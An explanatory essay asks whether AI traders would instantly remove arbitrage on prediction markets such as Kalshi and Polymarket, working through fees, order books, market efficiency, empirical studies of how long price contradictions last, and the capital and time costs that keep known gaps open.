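# Would AI traders instantly remove arbitrage in prediction markets, and what would that say about market efficiency?

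## The claim, and how prediction markets set prices

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as an election, a football match or a central bank's interest rate decision. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price, between one and 99 cents, can serve as a rough estimate of the event's probability. Burch (2026), in *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail?*, dates the first institutional market of this kind to 1988, at the University of Iowa. These markets stayed small for decades, until two American companies, Kalshi and Polymarket, turned them into a large business in 2025 and 2026. At the same time, AI systems were becoming good enough at forecasting to trade on them.

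Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* discusses those systems. "Superforecaster" usually means a person with an exceptional record of predicting events. The AI version is generally a commercial language model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. The blog's author judged the best AI forecasters too close to the best humans to say which were better, and repeated some startup founders' accounts of very large trading profits.

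Coco McShevitz objected in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that if AI forecasters exceed human ability, everyone in the market will presumably use similar ones, and any arbitrage will be "instantaneously collapsed". The comment used "arbitrage" loosely, for any profit from a wrong price. It also made a separate point, that chaotic systems defeat every forecaster, however intelligent. A second reader replied that the world produces new information every second, so gaps would keep opening and machines would keep closing them faster than a person could react, much as high-frequency traders and hedge funds already do in financial markets. The second reader at first thought this was a disagreement, but decided after another exchange that the two of them had agreed all along.

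One commenter argued that if AI forecasters are very good, everybody will have one and nobody can outdo the rest, and if they are not very good, they cannot beat the market. This leaves out the period when only some traders have a good forecaster. In another commenter's account of that period, the first firm to build one profits until its rivals notice and copy it, and then the market settles again. The post's author replied that arbitrage opportunities always disappear, and that what matters is who removes them, how completely and how quickly. Even if most traders correct prices to within 0.01% in milliseconds, the author argued, someone can still make money by correcting them to within 0.001% in nanoseconds. A commenter who is a professional high-frequency trader disagreed, saying that trading costs and doubts about how a contract will pay out mean that a faster trader does not necessarily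 earn more.

So the word "instantly" hides a good deal of machinery, and the place to start is with what happens when two people trade.

### A contract at 60 cents

*Prediction markets*, a survey of the industry by Gerlacher and Cohen (2026), gives the example of a contract that pays out if the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) cuts interest rates by the end of the year. Someone who pays 60 cents for YES makes 40 cents if there is a cut and loses the 60 cents if there is not. According to Polymarket, a new market has no price until the exchange matches two buyers whose offers add up to a dollar, such as 60 cents for YES and 40 cents for NO. The exchange turns that dollar into one YES share and one NO share and gives each buyer the side they paid for. One of them will collect the whole dollar. The exchange has no stake in the outcome, unlike a bookmaker, who takes the other side of every bet.

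Further offers then accumulate in the order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose the highest offer to buy YES (the bid) is 59 cents and the lowest offer to sell it (the ask) is 61. The two-cent gap is the bid-ask spread. Polymarket would display the midpoint, 60 cents, but anyone buying immediately pays 61 and anyone selling immediately receives 59. The price a trader gets also depends on the book's depth, which is the number of contracts on offer at each price. If only 200 contracts are for sale at 61 cents, someone who wants 1,000 will pay more for the other 800.

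A trader who posts a standing offer is a maker, and one who accepts it is a taker. Anyone can post an offer, but professional firms, including Susquehanna and Jump Trading, post many of them. A maker who buys at 59 cents and sells at 61 keeps the two-cent difference, but can lose money when news breaks. An offer to sell at 61 cents stays in the book until its owner cancels it, and if the Fed announces a rate cut in the meantime, whoever reads the announcement first can buy at a price that is now far too low. Bookmakers limit how much such customers can bet. As Gerlacher and Cohen point out, a maker on an exchange can't do that, and the exchanges offer makers lower fees, rebates and faster data to keep them posting offers.

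Fees come on top of the spread. A fee schedule that Kalshi filed with its federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, gives the formula

fee = 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), rounded up to the next cent,

where C is the number of contracts and P the price in dollars. The fee peaks at 1.75 cents per contract when the price is 50 cents and shrinks towards either end. Burch reported the same peak in July 2026. Makers pay less, and Kalshi's *Fees* page explains that they pay only if somebody accepts their offer. Polymarket charged almost nothing until March 2026, when it introduced fees for takers at rates that depend on the subject. Its makers still trade free, as does everyone in its markets on geopolitics.

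At Kalshi's rates, 100 YES contracts at 61 cents cost $61 plus a $1.67 fee, so a taker who plans to hold them until the market settles must put the chance of a cut above 62.67% to expect a profit. A taker who buys 100 NO contracts at 41 cents pays a $1.70 fee and must put that chance below 57.3%. A taker whose estimate is between those figures has no reason to trade. The displayed price could therefore be wrong by two percentage points in either direction, and no taker would profit from correcting it, even if they all knew. A maker can trade inside that range by posting a better offer, but has to wait for someone to accept it.

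The last step is resolution, when the exchange officially decides the outcome under the contract's written rules. Holders of the winning side then receive $1 per contract. Kalshi charges no fee at this step, according to its filed fee schedule. Holders can also sell to another trader at any time before resolution.

### When a price is a probability

The usual argument for reading 60 cents as 60% is based on expected profit. A trader who puts the probability at *q* and pays a price *p* expects to make an average of *q* − *p* per contract. The trader should therefore buy whenever *p* is below *q*, which pushes the price up. If traders have the same information, plenty of money and no aversion to risk, they will keep buying until the price equals their shared estimate.

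Real traders disagree and have limited funds, so the price carries less information than it seems to. The economist Charles Manski showed this in 2006 for traders who care only about expected profit and stake everything they have. At 60 cents, a share *s* of the money buys YES and gets *s*/0.60 contracts per dollar of the total, while the rest buys NO and gets (1 − *s*)/0.40. Each YES needs a matching NO, so the two numbers must be equal, which makes *s* 60%. We can infer from the price only that 60% of the money belongs to people who put the chance above 60%. Those people might all be certain of a cut, or barely over the line, and the average belief, weighted by money, could lie anywhere from 36% to 84%. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in the same year that this assumes unusually reckless traders. If traders stake more when they see a bigger gap between the price and their own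 estimate, and hold back as their potential losses grow, the price comes out at or near the average belief. (Under logarithmic utility, a standard description of caution, it equals the average weighted by wealth.) Their assumption is closer to how a professional bets, so 60 cents is a fair first guess at the average belief weighted by money, though that belief may be wrong.

Reading a price as a probability also requires a narrow spread. The high-frequency trader in the comments gave the example of a 20-cent bid and an 80-cent ask, which shows only that the probability is probably somewhere in between. When the spread exceeds ten cents, Polymarket displays the last traded price instead of the midpoint, and that trade may be old. Fees can also shift the price. Gerlacher and Cohen cite the statistician Harry Crane, who calculated that different fees made Kamala Harris's apparent chances in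 2024 range from about 46% to 52% across four markets. Waiting for a payout can also lower the price. If money earns 4% a year elsewhere and the exchange pays no interest, a 60% chance of a dollar in a year is worth just under 58 cents today.

A price also reflects the contract's exact wording, which may not match the event people have in mind. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* includes a complaint about traders who exploit resolution rules that depart from the common-sense meaning of the question. When the rules are ambiguous, a price of 60 cents is an estimate of the chance that the exchange will rule in the buyer's favor.

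### How large the exchanges are

Kalshi is now the larger of the two. Its monthly volume rose from $40 billion in August 2026 to nearly $100 billion in October, and its annualized revenue is more than $5 billion, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *IPO前再融一轮！传Kalshi再启私募融资，估值冲至650亿美元* (2026). Polymarket's American platform traded about $14.8 billion in October, and the company as a whole has annualized revenue above $1.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026). Combined monthly volume grew from $0.8 billion in July 2024 to $53 billion in July 2026, according to Radde's *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026).

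Volume figures can make these markets look larger than they are, though. Burch explains that Kalshi counts every contract at its $1 face value, so a purchase at 60 cents adds a dollar to its total, while Polymarket has counted only the 60 cents. Burch cites a Columbia University estimate that about a quarter of Polymarket's past volume was wash trading, in which people in effect trade with themselves to inflate the figures.

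Trading volume across all prediction markets depends heavily on how it is measured. For October 2026, Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) gives $123.6 billion at face value but only $22.7 billion in cash paid for contracts, or about $35 for each of 644 million trades. Open interest, the value of contracts still awaiting an outcome, was $3.1 billion. The numbers come from a16z crypto, part of a venture capital firm that has invested in Kalshi, so there is no reason to think they are too low. A perfect forecaster who gained an average of one cent on every dollar of open interest would make $31 million.

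Most of the trading is on sport, which makes up around 85% of Kalshi's volume and 39% of Polymarket's, according to Burch. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, found that the 2026 midterms drew $2.7 billion on the two exchanges, compared with $8.5 billion for the 2024 elections. Trading is also concentrated among a small share of participants. One analysis cited by Gerlacher and Cohen attributes 90% of Polymarket's volume to 2% of its users. At Kalshi, about 500 institutions account for a quarter of trading, even excluding market makers, according to *Kalshi Raised $1 Billion at a $40 Billion Valuation* (2026). Anyone who starts trading with a clever program is therefore already competing with professionals.

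### What it means for a market to be efficient

McShevitz's objection draws on the older idea of market efficiency. Economists call a market efficient to the degree that its prices already reflect the available information, so that nobody can use that information to earn an excess profit after costs. Eugene Fama's 1970 review article *Efficient Capital Markets* gave the efficient-market hypothesis its three standard forms, which differ in which information they count as available.

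- In the weak form, prices reflect everything in the record of past prices. Nobody could profit from the Fed contract by studying its chart.
- In the semi-strong form, prices reflect all public information, and reading the inflation figures or the Fed's published minutes would not help either.
- In the strong form they reflect private information as well. Even a member of the Fed's committee who knew how the vote would go could not make money from it.

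The argument for something like this is that a known profit attracts traders, and their trading removes it. Suppose traders noticed that the Fed contract always rose from 60 to 65 cents on Mondays. They would buy on Sunday, raising Sunday's price until the remaining gain no longer covered the spread and the fee. No one has to intend this, and most traders need not be clever. Some of them just need to know about the pattern, have the money to act on it and expect to profit. If any of these conditions is missing, the argument fails. AI forecasters most directly affect the first condition, because they make knowledge easier to get. They don't by themselves lower fees or settle disputed contracts.

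A price can be efficient even when nobody knows what will happen. If the best estimate from the available information is 60%, then 60 cents is an efficient price. Such events will still fail to occur about four times in ten, so a single surprise is weak evidence that a price was inefficient. About 60 of every 100 separate contracts priced at 60 cents should pay out, and forecasters call prices that pass this test calibrated.

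Calibration is a weaker property than efficiency. Suppose public information would have split those 100 contracts into 50 with an 80% chance of paying and 50 with a 40% chance. About 60 would pay, as the prices implied, but a trader who used that information could have bought the better half at 60 cents and made an average of 20 cents per contract before costs. Usable information that the price left out is evidence against efficiency. Prediction markets are a good place to look for it because each contract ends at $1 or nothing. Investors never see a share's true value so clearly, and tests on share prices have to assume some theory of what return investors should expect.

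### Three sources of profit

The commenters used "arbitrage" for several different ways of making money, and competition does not work on all of them at the same speed.

*Riskless arbitrage* means trading a set of contracts whose combined payoff exceeds its cost whatever happens. If YES on the Fed contract costs 61 cents on one exchange and NO on an identical contract costs 36 cents on another, a trader can buy both for 97 cents and is sure to collect a dollar. Kalshi's fee on the YES side would take 1.67 cents of the three-cent profit. A simple program can search for such gaps all day, because finding them takes only arithmetic and no opinion about interest rates. This is therefore the kind of arbitrage that AI traders should be most likely to remove instantly.

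*Latency arbitrage* is profit from trading on public news before others have updated their offers. Suppose the Fed announces a rate cut while someone's offer to sell YES at 61 cents is still in the book. The contract is now worth almost a dollar, so the first trader to accept the offer makes about 37 cents after the fee. This too takes no forecasting skill, only speed, because everyone who has read the announcement agrees on the value. The second commenter had this kind of arbitrage in mind, where new gaps keep appearing but close quickly.

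A *forecasting edge* is the profit a trader can expect from having a more accurate probability than the market price implies. Suppose the true chance of a cut is 70% and one trader has worked this out. Buying at 61 cents plus the fee has an expected profit of 7.33 cents per contract, but the trader loses the whole stake three times in ten. Rivals have trouble copying such an edge because it is hard to see. With results that vary this much, it takes about 160 separate bets of the same quality before the average profit is two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Until those contracts resolve, even the trader has limited grounds for confidence that the edge is real.

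## Prices that contradict each other, and how long they last

A program looks for riskless arbitrage by checking whether a set of prices is consistent, meaning that some assignment of probabilities to the possible outcomes would make every price fair. If no assignment would, a trader can combine bets that together win whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out their connection to the laws of probability in the 1930s. On prediction markets, most of the checks are simple sums.

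### What consistent prices look like

The simplest check for contradictory prices uses a single contract. Either YES or NO will pay $1, never both, so the two should cost $1 together. If they cost less, a trader can buy both and wait for the dollar. If they sell for $1.03 together, a trader can give the exchange $1 for one of each and sell both. The check should use prices a trader can actually get, which are asks when buying and bids when selling, so two midpoints that add up to 98 cents don't establish an arbitrage.

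The same check works for identical contracts on two exchanges, as in the earlier Fed example. Rothschild and Pennock report in *The Extent of Price Misalignment* that in October 2012, traders could buy a contract on Mitt Romney winning the US presidency for 19.6 cents on Betfair while buyers on Intrade were offering 29.8 cents.

Now suppose that an election has three candidates, A, B and C, one of whom must win, and that each has a separate contract. A trader who owns YES on all three will collect exactly $1, so the three prices should add up to $1. If the asks are 40, 33 and 24 cents, the trader can buy the set for 97 cents and make three cents whoever wins.

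A hundred such sets would earn $3 before fees. At the rates in Kalshi's filed schedule, the fees on the three purchases would be $1.68, $1.55 and $1.28, so the trader would lose $1.51 whatever the outcome. In a Polymarket market on geopolitics, where takers pay no fee, the trader would keep the $3. Whether the same three prices offer a riskless profit therefore depends on the fees.

The trader also needs enough depth in all three order books, because the smallest offer limits how many sets the trader can buy. And the purchases have to go through together. If somebody else takes the last cheap contracts on C after the trader has bought A and B, the trader is left with an ordinary bet that C will lose.

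The list of outcomes must also be complete. If an outsider could still enter the race and win, all three contracts might pay nothing, so 97 cents might be a fair price for the set.

Prices can also contradict each other when one event cannot happen without another. The first event cannot be more likely than the second, so it should not cost more. For example, a basketball team that wins by at least two points has won the game. Suppose buyers are bidding 60 cents for "the home team wins by at least two" while "the home team wins" is for sale at 57. A trader can buy YES on "the home team wins" for 57 cents and NO on "the home team wins by at least two" for 40, a total of 97 cents. If the home team wins by two or more, the YES contract pays a dollar. If it loses, the NO contract pays a dollar. If it wins by exactly one point, both contracts pay and the trader collects $2.

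All these checks are cases of a more general one. Each possible result can be written as a row of ones and zeros showing which contracts would pay. For "wins by at least two" and "wins", in that order, the possible rows are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), but not (1, 0). A set of prices is consistent exactly when it is a weighted average of the possible rows, with probabilities as the weights. The first number is no larger than the second in every possible row, so the same is true of any average of them. Prices of 60 and 57 cents are therefore inconsistent.

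Mathematicians call the set of all such averages a convex hull. *Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets* (Shi et al., 2026) proves that prices outside it always allow arbitrage. The paper then uses integer programming, a technique for choosing the best combination of many yes-or-no options, to find the most profitable set of contracts to buy. This method can find contradictions spread over many contracts, which a person comparing two prices at a time would miss.

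### Exchanging NO contracts for cash

The trader who bought all three candidates at 97 cents has to wait for the election to collect. Polymarket removed this wait for some trades in November 2023 with a program called the NegRisk Adapter. It lets a trader hand in NO contracts on some outcomes and receive cash, plus YES contracts on the outcomes that are left. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, set out why the exchange is fair. With three candidates, NO on A and NO on B together pay the same as a dollar plus YES on C:

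| Winner | NO on A | NO on B | Both together | $1 plus YES on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| B | $1 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| C | $1 | $1 | $2 | $2 |

The rule extends to any number of outcomes. Each NO contract is worth a dollar minus the matching YES, so NO on *k* outcomes is worth *k* dollars minus the YES contracts on those outcomes. All the YES contracts in the market are together worth a dollar. Therefore

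NO on *k* outcomes = (*k* − 1) dollars + YES on every other outcome.

Suppose buyers are bidding 41, 35 and 27 cents for YES on candidates A, B and C, a total of $1.03. On Polymarket, a bid of 41 cents for YES is also an offer to sell NO at 59. A trader can buy NO on A at 59 cents and NO on B at 65, or $1.24 in all, exchange them for a dollar and YES on C, and sell that YES for 27 cents. The trader has $1.27 within seconds and can use the money again.

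Polymarket's Adapter offers no such exchange when the YES contracts are too cheap, as in the 97-cent example. The three contracts together are certain to pay a dollar, but the trader has to hold them until resolution or sell them earlier if the prices recover. A three-cent profit on 97 cents is a good return if the vote is tomorrow but a poor one if it is two years away.

Gebele and colleagues do not give Polymarket's reason for leaving this direction out, but they describe one technical obstacle. Some markets contain placeholders, which are spare slots for outcomes that can't win. The existing exchange may give a trader YES on a placeholder, which does no harm because it is worthless. The reverse exchange could give out NO on a placeholder, which is worth a dollar, and Polymarket would have collected nothing to pay for it. The reverse exchange would therefore first need a final list of the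 real outcomes. Their working prototype assumes such a list exists, and in a market with five outcomes it needs about 10% more computation than the existing exchange.

Other platforms handle the problem differently. On the crypto exchange Hyperliquid, a trader with some extra cash can make the reverse exchange in several steps. Kalshi returns part of the money invested in certain combinations of contracts before they resolve, though this can limit the trader's freedom to sell them.

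The missing exchange seems to matter. In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues counted 2,098 episodes in which the YES contracts were too cheap after fees and only 36 in which the NO contracts were. In older data from before the Adapter, when a formula set Polymarket's prices, the two counts were similar. The comparison covers different markets in different years, so it can't prove that the Adapter caused the change. Some of the 2,098 episodes may also not be pricing mistakes, since a dollar paid next year is worth less than a dollar today.

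### How quickly the gaps close

Evidence on contradictory YES and NO prices for the same contract comes mostly from basketball. In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) recorded the order books for 173 games between February 4 and March 4, 2026. Their program requested the books one at a time, taking 3.6 to 5.5 seconds for each full pass. In 75 million snapshots of 3,042 markets, it found 37 episodes in which a trader seemed able to buy both sides for less than a dollar or sell both for more. The team discarded 30 of them because they occurred after the game had ended, when market makers had withdrawn their offers.

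The other seven gaps lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. The program counted each gap as lasting from the snapshot in which it appeared until the next one, so 3.6 seconds is roughly the time between snapshots, and the gaps may have closed much sooner. A trader who put at most $100 into each would have made $210 in total.

Even those seven may not have been real. Polymarket keeps one pool of offers for each contract and displays it twice, once as a YES book and once as a NO book. The lowest NO ask is therefore always a dollar minus the highest YES bid, and the cost of buying both sides is

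YES ask + NO ask = YES ask + ($1 − YES bid) = $1 + the spread.

The combined price of buying a YES share and a NO share can fall below a dollar only if someone is bidding more for YES than someone else is asking, and the exchange would match those two people immediately. A program that reads the YES book a moment before the NO book can still record a total below a dollar that nobody could have traded on.

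Gebele and colleagues tested this by recording Polymarket's live data feed for a week in May 2026. In 308 million messages, the two books mirrored each other exactly except for 20 isolated errors, each affecting a single pair of entries. They concluded that such gaps are faults in the data. That is also the likelier explanation for the seven gaps Cheng and colleagues found, though it isn't certain, because they collected their data in a different way and in different months. If so, Polymarket's own matching software prevents this contradiction from reaching traders, so no AI could remove it faster.

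Traders do encounter contradictions between separate order books. Cheng and colleagues also looked for games in which a team's contract to win by more than a set margin cost more than its contract to win at all. They found 290 episodes, again excluding those after the game. All but 11 occurred during play, mostly in the last few minutes, when a single basket can change the odds sharply and one book may adjust before the other. The median episode during play lasted 16 seconds, and these contradictions were present for about 0.18% of playing time.

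The median return was about 1%. In 77% of the episodes, the standing offers limited a trader to an average of 14.8 pairs, for a profit of roughly 15 cents. The final score never fell between the two contracts, so none of the trades would have paid the double prize. Most of these games also took place before Polymarket introduced taker fees, which would now reduce or eliminate a 1% return.

The evidence is more mixed for sets of mutually exclusive outcomes. Gebele and colleagues replayed every change in Polymarket's order books during selected hours between April 14 and May 19, 2026, and report how long 624 price gaps lasted. Of these, 366 were open in both the first and last five minutes of the hour, so they lasted at least 50 minutes. Among the other 258, the median duration was 16 seconds for the 253 in which YES was too cheap and eight seconds for the five in which NO was too cheap. Five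 cases are too few to show that the Adapter makes gaps close faster.

The paper does not explain why 624 differs from the 2,134 episodes (2,098 plus 36) it counts elsewhere. The other 1,510 may have been open at the beginning or the end of a sampled hour but not both, which would leave their durations unknown. In that case, the long-lived share of all episodes could be well above or below 59% (366 of 624).

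Sampling by the hour also favors long gaps. A gap that stays open all day will appear in every hour sampled that day, and may be counted each time, while a 16-second gap appears only if it falls within a sampled hour. So the data show that a good number of gaps stay open for most of an hour or longer, but not that most gaps last an hour. These gaps stay open even though any program that can add up the asks could find them. Nearly all the gaps in this sample were of the kind that Polymarket's Adapter cannot cash in, so traders most likely see them and don't think they are worth the wait.

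The typical profit from gaps that can be cashed in fell as more traders joined. Gebele and colleagues searched 259 million trades in 32,702 events listed by the end of 2025 for people who had bought NO contracts and converted them almost immediately. The median profit per conversion was about $1 until July 2024, about 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and about eight cents by early 2026. Loss-making conversions also became more common. We would expect both changes from competition, although the mix of markets changed over the same period.

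A supposedly riskless trade can lose money because of how traders carry it out. In most conversions, the trader had bought at least one of the pieces as a maker, by posting an offer and waiting. This is cheaper than accepting someone else's price, but the prices of the other pieces can move before anyone accepts the offer. Traders who accepted standing offers for every piece converted less often but made more per conversion on average.

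### Why the estimates of total profit are so far apart

Gebele and colleagues attribute $1.12 million of profit to these trades. All but $32,000 of it came from conversions, and about three-quarters of the conversion profit went to ten accounts. A better-known estimate, in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and colleagues, 2025), is far higher, at $40 million of arbitrage profit on Polymarket from markets that resolved between April 1, 2024 and April 1, 2025. About $10.6 million came from trading YES and NO on the same contract, and $29 million from trading sets of mutually exclusive outcomes. Only about $95,000 came from contradictions between related markets, in a handful of pairs.

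For the same twelve months, the stricter method of Gebele and colleagues gives $291,424. They excluded YES and NO on the same contract because the two order books mirror each other. But the $29 million for mutually exclusive outcomes alone is still about a hundred times their figure.

Most of the remaining difference comes from how each team defined arbitrage. Both used records of completed trades, which show what a person bought and when, but not what else was for sale at that moment. Saguillo and colleagues grouped everything an account bought within 950 blockchain blocks, or roughly half an hour. Gebele and colleagues counted a conversion only if the trader had bought the pieces within about ten seconds beforehand, and a set held to resolution only if the trader had completed it within ten minutes.

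Suppose someone buys A at 40 cents at noon, B at 33 cents ten minutes later, and C at 24 cents at 12:25, after its price has dropped. They have paid 97 cents for a certain dollar, and the half-hour rule would count three cents of arbitrage. But the three prices may never have been available together. For 25 minutes the buyer risked C becoming more expensive, and the profit was partly a reward for that risk. Saguillo and colleagues also allowed for traders who left out unlikely outcomes, and estimated what the missing contracts would have cost, though someone who skips a candidate priced at two cents is betting that this candidate will lose.

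The half-hour rule may also explain how traders could make $10.6 million from YES and NO when the two books mirror each other. The maker in the earlier example bids 59 cents for YES and offers to sell it at 61. On Polymarket, that offer is the same as a bid of 39 cents for NO. If other traders accept both within half an hour, the maker has bought the pair for 98 cents. This looks like arbitrage in the trading record, but it is the maker's ordinary two-cent spread, which carries risk. Some of the $10.6 million probably came from such spreads.

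Comparing standing offers instead of trades avoids these problems, because the prices in an order book are available at the same time. Saguillo and colleagues had no order book records when they counted opportunities, so they used average trade prices and carried each one forward for up to 5,000 blocks, or nearly three hours, if no new trade took place. After news breaks, one candidate's old price can seem to contradict another's new price even when no one is still offering the old one.

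Order books are also limited, because they show which trades were available but not whether anyone made them. Gebele and colleagues could obtain full order books only from April 2026, after the trades they studied, so they couldn't match particular gaps to particular profits.

Some of the recorded profits may not be real. On December 12, 2025, three accounts made 75 conversions in seven minutes and apparently gained $381,748, while prices stayed close to 50 cents before and after. Gebele and colleagues suspected that related accounts were passing money to one another by posting and accepting artificial offers, so they excluded the episode, which would have raised their total by a third.

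The smaller estimate is closer to a measure of riskless arbitrage because it requires evidence that the trader locked in the profit quickly. But it understates the total because it leaves out trades between related markets and between exchanges. The $40 million estimate is broader and includes a good deal of skillful trading and market making that carried some risk, so it overstates the riskless profit a faster program could have collected.

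### Contradictions that depend on the wording

The relations between contracts described so far are easy for a program to use because somebody has already identified them. Polymarket labels its sets of exclusive outcomes, and every basketball game has the same kinds of contract, so a programmer can enter the rules once. Many other relations appear only in the contracts' text. If the Fed's rate is now 3.5%, "the rate will be below 3.25% on December 31" implies "the Fed will cut rates before the end of the year". A program cannot discover this from the two prices alone. Finding it takes a reader who knows the current rate and has checked how each contract defines a cut.

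Such relations are common. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) compared contracts across several exchanges and found 1,645 groups in which one broad contract had one or more stricter versions. The median prediction market lasted just over a day, but events with related contracts typically stayed open for several weeks, which gave traders more time to find a contradiction and wait for it to disappear.

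Contradictory prices across markets are hard to find because there are so many combinations to check. Two unrelated markets with three outcomes each can end in nine ways. If some of the nine are impossible, the markets are related and their prices constrain each other. To find every constraint, a program would have to compare each group of outcomes in one market with each group in the other. For two markets with ten outcomes each, that is about a million comparisons, and an exchange has many thousands of markets. Saguillo and colleagues narrowed the search to markets that were close in time and similar in topic, used a language model to look for logical connections in their descriptions, and had experts check the results.

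The $95,000 in profit from contradictions between related markets was tiny next to the other totals. This could mean that such contradictions were rare, or that few traders in 2024 could find them. Profit records can't distinguish between the two, because a contradiction that nobody notices produces no trades.

Shi and colleagues looked for the gaps themselves, on a much larger scale. They used exchange labels and an analysis of the resolution rules to identify 1.9 million logical relations covering more than 255,000 contracts, which can form about 32 billion pairs. They then replayed Polymarket's order books and simulated a trader who bought every profitable set in full and reinvested the money as contracts resolved. Among the sets that had resolved, this ideal trader earned a riskless 3.5% a week after spreads and fees, which would multiply the starting money about sixfold if compounded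 for a year.

A trader is unlikely to earn this in practice, because in a replay no rival gets to an offer first and no maker changes prices after noticing that somebody keeps buying. Counting only sets that have already resolved may also favor quick trades, which would raise the weekly rate. And a high rate of return can still yield little money. A gain of half a percent a day on contracts that resolve the same day comes to about 3.5% a week, but the basketball episodes show how little a trader may be able to invest each time. Still, the simulation is evidence that traders left many contradictions in place in 2026, two years after the simpler conversions started to become less profitable.

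Shi and colleagues also found that opportunities lasted longer, and fewer traders seemed to pursue them, when the relations were harder to discover and the trades cost more to carry out. This fits the rest of the evidence. Polymarket's software prevents a mismatch between YES and NO, and traders usually correct the standard basketball contracts in seconds. Contradictions last longer when finding them requires comparing two sets of resolution rules. But the finding combines the difficulty of discovery with the cost of trading, so we can't use it to determine how much of the delay comes from reading the rules. A gap can also last when everyone can see it, as with the sets of exclusive outcomes that stay too cheap for most of an hour.

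Language models can help most with reading the contracts. They are slower than ordinary trading programs, but a model needs to compare two contracts only once, when the newer one opens. After that, checking the prices is simple arithmetic. Cheaper and better models should therefore make many obscure contradictions easy to spot. Traders would then close them about as quickly as they close the basketball gaps, provided they can get their money back soon enough to make the trade worthwhile.

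Models can also detect contradictions without a special search. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a language model forecasting precipitation in Dallas. The market's price for more than three inches was higher than its price for more than two, which is impossible if both are probabilities. The model treated the prices as unreliable and gave more weight to weather reports. It did not attempt a riskless trade, so its bet relied on a forecasting edge and could have lost.

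Language models can also give probabilities that contradict each other. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measured how much an opponent could win with certainty by betting against a model's probabilities for stock returns. Contradictions were common and often large. They were worse when the events had many logical connections, even for models that did well on simpler questions. A trader who posted offers directly from such a model would give everyone else riskless arbitrage, so AI traders could add contradictions to the market as well as remove them.

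Misreading a contract is more expensive still. Suppose a trader buys a set of three contracts for 97 cents because a model classified them as covering every possible outcome. If the rules allow a fourth outcome and it occurs, the trader loses the whole 97 cents instead of gaining three. The trader will lose money overall if this happens in more than three of every hundred such trades.

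## What keeps known gaps open

Someone who spends 97 cents on a set of contracts that will pay a dollar also has to pay fees, wait for the dollar and take several small risks, even though the trade is called "riskless". If these costs come to more than three cents, the gap can stay open even when every trader, however clever, can see it.

### Arbitrage needs somebody's money

Real arbitrage requires capital, unlike the textbook version. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why with an example from German government bond futures. Suppose that identical contracts cost 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits a total of 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. The profit will be 5,000 marks when the prices meet. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the arbitrageur immediately owes that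 exchange another 5,000 marks. An arbitrageur who can't pay has to close the trade at a loss, even though holding it until the prices met would have made a profit.

Arbitrageurs who manage other people's money have a further problem. Their clients often don't understand the trades, partly because arbitrageurs keep their methods secret, so the clients judge them by results. A loss might be bad luck or bad judgment, and it can be reasonable for a client to withdraw money after one, even if the opportunity has just become better. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the money a fund has left after a price change is

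F₂ = F₁ − a × D₁ × (1 − p₂/p₁),

where F₁ is the money it started with, D₁ the amount it invested, p₁ and p₂ the old and new prices, and *a* the clients' sensitivity to losses. Suppose a fund has invested all of its $10 million and the price falls by 10%. If *a* is 1, the fund loses $1 million and the clients leave the rest alone. If *a* is 3, they also withdraw $2 million, so the fund has to sell when the asset is cheapest. A manager who sees this coming will invest less in the first place.

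Traders on prediction markets generally pay the full price at the start, so the exchange can't demand more money later, but a fund's clients can still withdraw theirs. Suppose a fund buys YES at 61 cents on one exchange and NO at 36 on another, and the gap then widens until the pair would sell for only 90 cents. The pair will still pay a dollar at resolution, but until then the clients see a seven-cent loss. If they withdraw early and the fund has to sell the pair, it takes that loss.

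### What three cents are worth

A trader who pays 97 cents and collects a dollar earns 3.1%. Whether that is a good return depends on the wait.

| Time until payment | Annual return on 97 cents | Price at which a sure dollar earns 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 390% | 99.9 cents |
| Six months | 6.3% | 98.1 cents |
| Two years | 1.5% | 92.5 cents |

To earn 390%, the trader would have to find an equally good trade every week for a year and reinvest everything, which is unrealistic. The 4% is the rate Polymarket pays on some long-running positions, used here as a benchmark for low-risk returns. At that rate, a three-cent gap is not worth closing if the wait is longer than about nine months.

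Prices on Polymarket seem to reflect the return traders want for tying up their money. For months, NO on "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" traded at around 96 cents. A buyer at that price would earn 4.2% for leaving the money there for most of the year. Gebele and Matthes (2026) point out in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* that the price therefore need not mean traders saw a 4% chance of the Second Coming.

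They model the price of a contract as

price = probability × D(τ),

where τ is the time until payment and D, which is at most 1, is the discount for waiting. Doubt about the outcome and a long wait both lower the price, so it is hard to tell them apart. Gebele and Matthes therefore chose Polymarket contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week. They then looked at the highest prices for each length of wait, where doubt should be smallest. These prices implied that traders wanted an average return of between 3.06% and 6.89% a year, depending on how close to the very top of the price range the two researchers drew the line. Long-dated favorites tend to look too cheap, and correcting for the discount removed 48% to 88% of that tendency.

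The return estimates are probably somewhat high. They include any compensation for doubt about the outcome, and they exclude markets that later reversed sharply, which makes the remaining favorites look safer than they did at the time.

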